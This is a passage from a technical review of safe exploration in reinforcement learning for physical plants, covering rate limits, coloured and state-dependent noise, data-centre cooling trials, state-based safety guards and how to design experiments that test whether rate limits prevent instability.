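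They then compared three linear models, which differed in their training data:

- three hours of the random walk
- a week of ordinary logs from the existing controllers, or 56 times as much data
- three hours in which the agent always took the action that its current model considered best, without exploring

Each model controlled the floor for about a day. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, counting only periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. "Warmer" means that the incoming water was above 20.5 °C, and "high load" means that the servers ran above 70% of their maximum.

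| Training data | Low load, cooler water | Low load, warmer water | High load, cooler water | High load, warmer water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 84.3 | 85.8 | 142.4 | 144.6 | 110.2 |
| Ordinary logs | 94.4 | 93.8 | 149.4 | 148.9 | 117.9 |
| No exploration | 99.6 | 112.7 | 178.2 | 182.1 | 140.4 |

The model from the random walk had the lowest cost in all four conditions. Its cost was much lower than that of the agent that never explored, but only 3 to 11% lower than that of the log-based model. When all periods were included, not just comparable ones, the average costs of these two models were almost equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. The log-based model also tracked its targets less closely. With only about a day per model, the exact percentages are uncertain, but three hours of deliberate exploration clearly did at least as well as a week of routine data.

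Three hours were enough partly because a linear model needs only the slope of each relationship, which the team could estimate from a small part of the range. In the cooling loop, a 360-step walk with $\Delta$ = 1% and sensor errors of 0.2 °C would typically give $K$ to within about 1% if the heat load stayed constant. The server floor also had dozens of similar cooling units. Each followed its own random walk, and units in matching positions shared model parameters, so the team collected many experiments' worth of data at once.

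A nonlinear plant needs exploration over a wider range, because a slope measured at 50% opening may be wrong at 90%. Lazic and colleagues expected a neural network to need more than a few hours of exploration. After exploration ended, they kept the limit on increments as a constraint on every action the controller planned. They estimated that this controller could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, but they never ran the exploration or the controller without the limit.

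### How later cooling systems limited changes

In DeepMind and Google's trials at two commercial sites, Luo and colleagues let the agent explore on live equipment in 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times a day. For each continuous setpoint, the agent considered raising or lowering the previous value by an amount between a smallest and a largest permitted step. The candidates included more small changes than large ones. With a smallest step of 0.1 and a largest of 10, for example, half the changes would be smaller than 1.

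The agent discarded actions that its model predicted would violate a constraint. When exploring, it favoured actions that looked promising but for which its ten neural networks gave differing predictions, because it could learn the most from them. A separate rule prevented chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours.

Luo and colleagues present the range of step sizes as a way to search for both fine and coarse adjustments, and do not say that it prevented instability. Over three months at each site, the agent saved about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other. It respected limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the conventional controller. The researchers had no time to test the system with individual parts removed, so the contribution of the step limit is unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the work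 as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

Other teams avoided exploring on the plant. In Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the agent explores in a physics-based simulator and then sets the airflow in real data centres. It reduced fan energy by 20% at one pilot region. In its description, Meta mentions no limit on how fast the airflow setpoint may change.

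Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent entirely on logs and ran it for 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre. It saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy without a safety violation. Ordinary logs worked better for them than for Google, perhaps because they had 15 to 20 months of data and built knowledge of the room's layout and physics into their model. They also trained the policy to stay close to the logged actions.

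Their software contains a rate limit that they do not describe as one. Every five minutes, it sends the fans and valves the average of the policy's latest five outputs. Two successive averages differ by

$$\bar a_t - \bar a_{t-1} = \frac{a_t - a_{t-5}}{5},$$

so no command can change by more than a fifth of the actuator's range per step. This is a loose limit. A sudden 20% change in the example valve would put the temperature 10 °C away from its new steady state. The long safe run is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it did not test exploration, and the team did not compare it with a version without averaging.

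The newest cooling agents need to act quickly, which is a reason to avoid tight limits. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells such agents, developed one for liquid-cooled AI chips, whose power can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. The agent monitors the chips' power use and adjusts the cooling before the coolant warms up. Phaidra reports that the agent responds in under 10 seconds and reduces temperature overshoot by 75 to 80%. A valve limited to 0.1% per second would take 100 seconds to open by 10%, which would cancel much of the benefit of acting early. On a 100 MW cluster, Phaidra trained agents in simulation and then let them keep learning on the live system.

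*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that algorithms for learned cooling have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. The gap is especially wide for rate limits. The Google, DeepMind and Zhan teams all limited how far an action could change per step, but none measured the effect.

### Noise that is smooth by design

An engineer can explore with noise that changes slowly, instead of generating white noise and letting a limiter smooth it. Coloured noise changes slowly because more of its power is at low frequencies. Its power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $f^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is 0 for white noise, 1 for pink and 2 for red. All three can have the same standard deviation, so they cover the same range of actions at different speeds.

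López and Cruz compared them on four simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, training each version 30 times per task. They also tested generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), which Raffin and colleagues developed for real robots. The table gives learning efficiency (the average success rate over all of training) in standard deviations above or below white noise.

| Exploration | Learning efficiency | Jerk relative to white noise |
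|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pink noise | +0.35 | 0.53 |
| Red noise | +0.26 | 0.32 |
| gSDE | −0.75 | 0.44 |

Red noise removed two-thirds of the jerk, and learning was still slightly faster on average than with white noise. The speedup came mainly from the easiest task, reaching for a target. On a task that required picking up a block, learning was significantly slower with 15 of the 48 coloured schedules than with white noise, and none led to a significantly higher final success rate. The best colour also depends on the algorithm. For PPO, which learns only from its current policy's recent actions, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) recommends a milder $\beta$ of 0.5.

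gSDE makes the noise a function of the plant's state:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \theta_\varepsilon\, z(s_t).$$

Here $z(s_t)$ are features that the policy network computes from the state, and $\theta_\varepsilon$ is a set of random weights that the algorithm redraws every few steps. Between draws, the same state produces the same deviation from the preferred action. In the cooling loop, a settled temperature would therefore give a constant valve offset. If the algorithm redrew the weights every three minutes, most of each offset's effect on the temperature would appear before the next draw.

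Raffin and colleagues tried gSDE on the robot neck, where white noise had been damaging the tendons. With the same loose limit of 5 N per step, they could now train for two hours. They also trained a policy for two hours with a low-pass filter on its actions. The gSDE policy had about half the jitter of the filtered one (0.20° per step against 0.38°) and a similar orientation error, but a somewhat larger position error. Using gSDE without a simulator or a filter, they also taught a four-legged robot to walk in about eight hours and a model car to drive around a track in under 30 minutes. They did not test white noise on these two robots, so the results show that gSDE is practical on hardware but not that it was necessary. *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports smoother and safer movement on real robots with time-correlated noise.

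The two main studies had conflicting results on which method leads to better learning. On four simulated walking and running tasks, Raffin and colleagues found that gSDE matched or beat white noise, while slowly drifting noise earned lower rewards. López and Cruz found nearly the opposite. One likely reason is that López and Cruz redrew the gSDE weights only once per episode. Raffin and colleagues got their best results by redrawing them every eight steps, and found that this interval mattered more than any other setting. An engineer should therefore try both methods in simulation before choosing one for a new plant.

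Neither method replaces a limiter. In Raffin and colleagues' simulations, gSDE with redraws every eight steps still had a continuity cost of 2.4 to 4.1, which corresponds to typical jumps of 15 to 20% of the range. For slowly drifting noise to vary the example valve by 10% while keeping 99.7% of its increments within 1%, it must drift so slowly that it takes about five hours to lose most of its correlation with an earlier position. Even then, it exceeds the limit more than 20 times a day. It is more practical to use somewhat faster noise and let the limiter restrict the moves that are too large.

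If the policy and the state-dependent noise are both linear in the state, each draw of $\theta_\varepsilon$ amounts to a random change in the controller's feedback gains. The rate and position limits contain the effects of a bad draw on a stable plant, but on an unstable plant a bad draw can remove the feedback that keeps the plant at its operating point, so a separate stabilising controller has to remain active.

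### Checking whether the data are rich enough

A long log can contain almost no information about what an actuator does. Suppose a conventional controller holds the example loop at exactly 20 °C. When the heat load rises, the controller opens the valve by 10% and the temperature stays at 20 °C. A model fitted only to valve position and temperature will predict that moving the valve has no effect on the temperature.

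Both cooling teams met this problem. At Google, the existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature. Lazic and colleagues warned that a model trained on such logs may learn this rule instead of the effect of the valves. Luo and colleagues found that their networks often ignored the actions and still predicted well, because the conventional controller had hardly varied them. Their fix included discarding the conventional controller's logs, although these were about ten times larger than the agent's own, and giving the networks fewer input measurements.

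Several checks can reveal the problem before an agent acts on its model. They all need the applied actions, not just the requested ones.

1. Plot how much time each actuator spent in each part of its range, separately for light and heavy loads. For a random walk, compare the spread with $\Delta\sqrt{n/3}$. A much smaller spread suggests that a position limit or a feedback controller is holding the actuator back.
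2. Check whether the measurements and disturbances already predict the action. If the valve opening is a fixed function of temperature and heat load, more of the same data will not help. The added exploration must account for a visible part of the valve's movement.
3. Check whether the model's inputs vary independently. In a 360-step random walk, successive valve settings have a correlation of about 0.99. A model that uses the last five settings can then estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each one, so it may get the plant's response time wrong. Longer runs in one direction, followed by pauses, separate them better.
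4. Fit the model to two separate halves of the data. If the estimated effect of the valve differs greatly between them, the data are too few or conditions have changed.
5. Change one action in the fitted model and compare the response with what engineers expect. For the example loop, opening the valve by 10% should cool it by about 0.8 °C after 10 s, 3.2 °C after one minute and eventually 5 °C.

Luo and colleagues turned the last check into a formal test. With help from cooling experts, they collected a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's temperature setpoint rises by 0.5 °F. They combined the model's errors on these relationships into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Ordinary prediction error was a poor guide, and they sometimes accepted a larger error to get a model that responded correctly to actions.

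If the data fail these checks, the engineer can keep the same rate limit and get more information per hour by having the agent explore a narrower range or move in one direction for longer. The agent may also have to explore again when conditions change. Lazic and colleagues expected this for unusual weather and gradual drift. In Luo and colleagues' trials, equipment wear and sensor recalibration changed the data within months.

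## Measuring the cost and testing whether the limit prevents instability

A rate limit slows the agent's mistaken actions, but it also slows its response to real disturbances. An engineer can calculate the effect of this slower response on the cooling loop. Testing whether the limit prevents instability during learning is harder, because it requires comparing agents that differ only in the limit.

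### What the limit costs when the load changes

Suppose the loop is at its target when the heat load suddenly rises by as much as an extra 20% of valve opening can remove. Each percent is worth 0.5 °C, so $T_0$ rises by $D$ = 10 °C. The controller notices at once and opens the valve at full permitted speed. If $x$ is the temperature's distance above target, then

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = D - KRt - x$$

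until the valve has opened by the full 20%. Starting from $x = 0$, the solution is

$$x(t) = (D + KR\tau)\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right) - KRt,$$

and setting its slope to zero gives the peak:

$$x_{\max} = D - KR\tau\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{D}{KR\tau}\right).$$

With $R$ = 0.1% per second, $KR\tau$ is 3 °C and the temperature peaks 5.6 °C above target after 88 s. With $R$ = 0.5% per second, $KR\tau$ is 15 °C and the temperature peaks 2.3 °C above target after 31 s.

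The same quantity, $KR\tau$, also bounds how far exploration can move the temperature from its steady state. Raising the rate limit therefore improves the response to the load but weakens the protection. The third column of the table gives the deviation summed over the whole disturbance, and the last column gives the margin an alarm needs if the fallback holds the valve still after 60 s.

| Rate limit (% per second) | Peak after the load rises | Accumulated deviation | Largest distance from steady state | Alarm margin |
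|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3 °C | 83 °C·min | 0.6 °C | 1.2 °C |
| 0.1 | 5.6 °C | 17 °C·min | 3 °C | 6 °C |
| 0.2 | 4.1 °C | 8 °C·min | 6 °C | 12 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.3 °C | 3 °C·min | 15 °C | 30 °C |

Raising the rate limit from 0.1 to 0.5% per second lowers the peak by 3.3 °C and raises the exploration bound by 12 °C. That is a poor trade-off while an untrained agent makes frequent mistakes, but it may be a good one later.

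The limit worsens control almost entirely during large load changes. If the load rises by only 2% of valve opening, the peak is 0.14 °C under the slower limit and 0.03 °C under the faster one. An engineer should therefore check the plant's records to see how often large changes occur before choosing the faster limit.

The calculation also assumes that the controller reacts instantly. If it reacts one 10 s step late, the temperature rises by 1.5 °C before the valve moves, and the peaks become 6.0 °C and 3.3 °C. If a forecast lets the valve start opening 85 s before the load arrives, the limit of 0.1% per second keeps the temperature within 2 °C of target. That is a smaller deviation than an instant reaction achieves at five times the speed.

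A learned policy won't respond as well as this ideal controller, so the final measurement has to come from trained agents running against recorded loads. Each agent should train under the limit it will be tested with. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a quadrotor policy trained with a safety layer correcting its actions had 41 to 45% lower position, velocity and attitude errors than a policy that received the layer only after training. *FAITH* likewise reports lower reward when the policy trains without its filter. Adding a limiter only after training is therefore likely to overstate the limiter's cost.

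### Relaxing the limit after training

Loosening a tight limit after training is risky because the policy was never trained on fast moves, and some of its learned behavior may be harmless only because of the limiter.

One such habit is requesting extreme positions, and the limiter hides this from the learner. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) compares this to integrator windup in conventional controllers. If the best rewards repeatedly come at the limit, training can push the policy's average output well beyond it. The open-or-shut policy described earlier is an extreme case. Raising its limit from 1% to 5% per step widens the cooling loop's temperature swing from about 0.2 °C to 0.9 °C either side of target.

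If a policy outputs increments as a fraction of $\Delta$, raising $\Delta$ makes every correction larger, including the small ones. Suppose a policy moves the valve by the full $\Delta$ whenever the error exceeds 0.1 °C, and by proportionally less for smaller errors. The loop settles with $\Delta$ = 1% but is unstable with $\Delta$ = 5%, where the valve moves 5% back and forth every 10 s while the temperature changes by only 0.1 °C either way. An operator watching the temperature would hardly notice, but the valve would wear out. Rescaling the output when $\Delta$ changes, so that the same error still produces the same movement, avoids this sudden change.

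The quadrotor policy crossed the ceiling of its permitted space in every test episode when its safety layer was switched off after training. That layer constrained where the aircraft could go, not just how fast its commands could change, so for rate limits the result is only a warning that a policy can come to depend on a protection that was present throughout training.

If the logs show that the agent rarely reaches its limit, there is little to gain from relaxing it. Otherwise the engineer can proceed in stages:

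1. Raise the limit by about half, which takes four stages to go from 0.1 to 0.5% per second.
2. Recalculate the alarm margin. At 0.15% per second it is already 9 °C.
3. With exploration off, test the policy in simulation against the largest expected disturbances.
4. Let the agent learn at the new limit before raising it again. Its old data contain no moves at the new speed, so the critic's estimates for them are guesses.

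### Guards that watch the plant's state

A state-based guard restricts the agent only when the plant's measured or predicted state becomes a concern, whereas a fixed rate limit always applies. The guard can reduce performance less, but it requires knowledge of the plant that a rate limiter does not need.

The oldest approach uses a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the plant a number that falls as the plant approaches its goal. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) allows the agent only actions that lower this number. If the number starts at $L$ and every action lowers it by at least $\delta$, the plant reaches its goal within $L/\delta$ steps (rounded up), even if the agent chooses among these actions at random.

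The test of the idea used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it up. The Lyapunov function was the energy that the pendulum still lacked. Each of four agents trained 25 times, with a time limit of 900 s per trial.

| Actions available to the agent | Success in first 10 test trials | Longest test trial | Average time, last 1,000 test trials |
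|---|---|---|---|
| Only controllers that add energy | 100% | 35 s | 21.0 s |
| These, plus constant torque either way | 96% | timed out | 19.8 s |
| Only constant torque either way | 82% | timed out | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque, plus a balancing controller | 50% | timed out | 18.7 s |

Only the first agent succeeded in every trial. The second had the same safe actions but could also choose others, and it sometimes failed. The guarantee made the final policy 12% slower than the least constrained agent's, because the quickest way up includes braking the pendulum hard to turn it round sooner, which removes energy. The last agent also had a different definition of success, so it is fairer to compare only the first three rows.

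Few engineers have a Lyapunov function for their plant. Dalal and colleagues instead learn a one-step prediction from data. If $c$ is a measurement that must stay below $C$, they assume

$$c_{t+1} \approx c_t + g(s_t)\cdot a_t,$$

where a neural network supplies $g$, the effect of the action. When the policy requests an action $\mu$ that would break the limit, their safety layer makes the smallest change that prevents it:

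$$a = \mu - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g\cdot\mu + c - C}{g\cdot g}\right).$$

The formula assumes that at most one such constraint needs correcting at a time. It also predicts no change when the action is zero, so in the cooling loop the action has to be the difference between the valve opening and the opening that holds the temperature steady. Suppose the steady opening is 60%, the temperature is 29 °C, the limit is 30 °C, and the policy requests an opening of 30%. At that opening, the temperature would reach 31.3 °C in 10 s. The layer changes the request to 47%, which brings the temperature to exactly 30 °C. One step later, the valve has to open to at least 58% to keep it there.

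A rate limit of 1% per step prevents that jump. If the limiter comes after the safety layer, a temperature that has been rising for several minutes can exceed 30 °C by about 0.9 °C, even if the valve reopens as fast as the limit allows. The limiter can therefore cause a safety layer that works without it to fail, unless the layer uses a lower value of $C$, predicts further ahead, or can bypass the limiter.

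In Dalal and colleagues' tests, agents with the layer never broke a constraint in ten runs on each of four simulated tasks. Penalising the agent for going near the boundary did not eliminate violations at any of six settings. However, they counted violations in evaluation episodes between the training episodes, so the counts do not directly measure violations during exploration. The layer's network had also learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end in a violation. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of changing it at every step, the network's predictions became more accurate but the layer became less safe. Data from a tightly rate-limited agent also vary slowly, so accurate predictions on such data are weak evidence that a guard will work.

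*Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies each component of the action by a learned factor between 0 and 1. A network chooses a small factor where it predicts constraint violations, and a second term in its training objective stops it from shrinking every action to zero. The method assumes that smaller actions are safer, which is false when the action is the position of a cooling valve, since zero means no cooling. If the factor were applied to changes in valve position instead, it would act as a rate limit that tightens near danger, but it would also slow the valve's opening when the loop is already too warm.

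On five simulated robots with a speed limit, the method reduced accumulated violations by a factor of up to 126 compared with other safe-learning algorithms. That largest reduction is for one robot and one competing algorithm, and each comparison used only three runs per method. On the same robot, one version of the method had about twice the violations of a competing algorithm. Violations also continued during learning. In one set of runs without added noise, the accumulated cost reached 412 after a million steps. The scaling network must be trained on violations before it can predict them, so it protects least at the start.

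The most relevant hardware test is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control* (Bedei, Koch and colleagues, 2025). The agent controlled a single-cylinder engine on a test bench, choosing two fuel injections and a valve timing for every combustion cycle. The engine ignited its fuel by compression alone. In this mode, one bad action can cause a damaging pressure rise or a misfire, and slowing the agent down would only delay it.

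Before training, an automatic procedure ran the engine for 68,000 cycles. It moved outwards from a safe setting in many directions and recorded where the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. It kept separate limits for different kinds of preceding cycle, because the exhaust gas left in the cylinder affects the next combustion. During learning, a guard compared each action with the nearest recorded limits, allowing a small tolerance. When an action was unsafe, the guard moved it back towards the safe setting and the agent received a penalty.

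In one class of cycles, the guard replaced 88.5% of the agent's actions early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The agent's performance levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, or two hours including pauses. In a validation run, its policy exceeded the pressure limit in 19 cycles. A neural-network controller without a pressure constraint exceeded it in 330, although it tracked the requested load slightly better. Mapping the limits for the guard took more cycles than training the policy, and the mapping procedure had to cross the limits to find them.

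Bedei and colleagues later switched the guard off and let the trained agent learn to use more ethanol, in a region the map did not cover. They reduced the exploration noise from 0.5 to 0.3 and changed the policy slowly. Pressure violations in the validation runs fell from 159 at the start to 64 and then 4. This is an encouraging example of gradual relaxation, although the agent still received penalties for high pressure. The starting policy had produced 19 violations in the first experiment, where it was trained, so a single validation run is evidently a rough measure of a policy's safety.

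Some guards hand over control instead of correcting the action. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a guard that switches to a cautious policy whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic prediction of the cost to come, would exceed a budget. They trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres at 60 decisions per second. In five repetitions, measured costs stayed within the budget throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy. The guarantee covers expected total cost, so it would allow an occasional collision if the average stayed low enough.

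### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same agent with and without a rate limit, changed nothing else, and counted how often the plant became unstable during learning. None of the work described earlier makes this comparison, including the DD-SRad tests by Liao and colleagues, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, the heat-pump tests and the data-centre trials.

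*SLowRL* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because it reports both failures during learning and the size of the increments as a legged robot's trot and jump are fine-tuned. On the trot, ordinary fine-tuning caused an average of 14.25 failures per run, such as falls and collisions, and 7.5 with added safety mechanisms. A method that adjusts the network in only a few directions caused none in four runs. Over that method's training, increments shrank by 89% on the trot and 36% on the jump. Smoother actions and fewer failures went together, but both followed from a different way of updating the network. The study did not limit the increments separately to see whether that would stop the failures.

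Other comparisons change two things at once. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that removing a run-time guard doubled a measure of state deviation on a cart-pole and tripled it on a quadrotor. That change also removed the penalty for triggering the guard, so either removal could have caused the increases.

One experiment isolates the effect of a speed limit, but only on a controller that had already been trained. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026), a small language model that chose from a fixed set of commands produced rougher motion than a conventional controller, which also had a lower speed cap. Applying the same cap to the language model narrowed the gap in jerk from 50% to 8% with no loss of success, so most of the gap came from the difference in caps. This is good evidence that a limit can smooth motion, but the experiment did not test whether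 a limit prevents failures during learning.

Experience with real machines cannot easily show whether a rate limit prevents instability, because engineers seldom rely on one protection. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a checklist for robot software, requires a range limit, a limit per step, a rate limit, a watchdog for missing commands and a monitor for dangerous tilting. If a robot with all five never falls, engineers cannot tell from that which of them mattered.

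### A test that isolates the limit

The missing experiment needs the same learner under each kind of protection, first in simulation. For the cooling loop, five versions are enough to separate the effects:

- no added limit, so that only the motor's speed of 1% per second and the valve's full range apply
- a position limit of 40 to 60%
- a rate limit of 0.1% per second
- both limits
- a guard that reads the temperature every 10 s and, at 4 °C above normal, hands the valve to a fallback controller that opens it at motor speed

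The expected results are calculated for a faulty policy that starts closing the valve as fast as it can, with the valve initially at 50% and the load constant. The last row adds a sixth version, in which the rate limit applies to the agent but not to the fallback.

| Version | Rise after one minute | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 10.6 °C | 25 °C |
| Position limit | 3.0 °C | 5 °C |
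| Rate limit | 1.1 °C | 25 °C |
| Both limits | 1.1 °C | 5 °C |
| Guard | 8.0 °C | 8.1 °C |
| Guard and rate limit | 1.1 °C | 4.4 °C |

The rate limit alone leaves the largest rise unchanged, but it nearly halves the rise that the guard permits. This is a prediction for one simple fault. The experiment would show whether such faults are common while an agent learns, and whether the limit itself causes oscillations.

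For a fair comparison, every version of the agent should receive the previous valve position as an input, use the same form of action and noise, and get the same amount of tuning. If the rate-limited agent outputs increments while the others output positions, differences in the results could come from the kind of policy as well as the limit.

A more serious problem is that a rate-limited agent explores more slowly. In one day it may never reach the valve openings that cause instability, and so appear safer than an agent that reached them in the first hour. The test should compare the agents after equal operating time, and again once they have covered the same range of openings or reached the same performance. If the rate-limited agent is no safer in the second comparison, the limit only delayed the failures.

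The test should include at least one other plant, because the cooling loop cannot run away. The lightly damped plant described earlier should benefit most from a rate limit. An unstable plant should become harder to recover if the limit also applies to its stabilising controller. Confirming this predicted harm would make a finding of benefit elsewhere more convincing.

The main measures are these:

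- **Shutdowns** per hour of operation. A count per run would flatter a version whose runs end early.
- **Peak excursion**, and the number of steps outside the permitted range. Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, count every such step as a mistake, and point out that the average can shrink towards zero while the total keeps growing.
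- **Oscillation**, for example the number of alternating swings larger than 1 °C, with their period.
- **Fallback activations**, and the share of time that the fallback is in control. An agent that the guard constantly overrides may have no shutdowns and still be dangerous.
- **Share of steps at the limit**, with the size of the original requests, which reveals whether the policy has drifted far beyond what it is allowed to do.

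Reward during and after training should be reported alongside these measures, since an agent that hardly moves the valve would score well on all of them. Each finished policy is also worth testing with its protection on and off. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) examines how run-time guards affect both training and the trained agent.

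Combinations of protections can matter as much as single ones, and testing each protection only by itself cannot show their combined effect. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) is a good example to follow. It tested every combination of three changes to training: filtering unsafe actions, penalising the agent when the filter corrects it, and starting only from safe states. Using all three gave the fewest violations and the highest reward, although training took five times as long as with none.

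### How many runs are enough

At 95% confidence, thirty training runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. If each run had a 9.5% chance of failing, thirty in a row would still succeed 5% of the time, because $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299.

Comparing the controller with and without the limit is harder. If six of 30 runs fail without the limit and none of 30 fail with it, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). With three failures against none, the probability is 24%, which is too high to support a safety claim. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% requires about 435 runs per version.

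Each training run should count as one trial, however many control steps it contains, because those steps share one network and one history. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023) is a useful precedent. It reports 50 simulated training runs for each variant of a quadrotor controller, with the policies from ten of those runs flown on a real aircraft. Tests should also cover varied conditions. Ho and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated cart-pole with 900 combinations of plant parameters, noise and disturbances.

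The runs are more informative if every version gets the same random seeds, loads and sensor noise, so that each run has a direct counterpart in the other versions. It also helps to analyse peak excursions as well as failures, because they distinguish runs that nearly ended in a shutdown from runs that never came close. The engineer should fix the failure threshold and the main measure before looking at any results.

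Only the versions that survive simulation should go on the real plant, where crossing an alarm level well inside the safe range can count as failure. Alternating the versions in random order over several weeks keeps hot weather from favouring one of them. An engineer with less time can test the limiter directly by having a fallback ready and replacing the policy for one minute with a command that closes the valve. If the cooling loop behaves as calculated, the temperature will rise by 3.0 °C with the position limit alone and by 1.1 °C with both limits.
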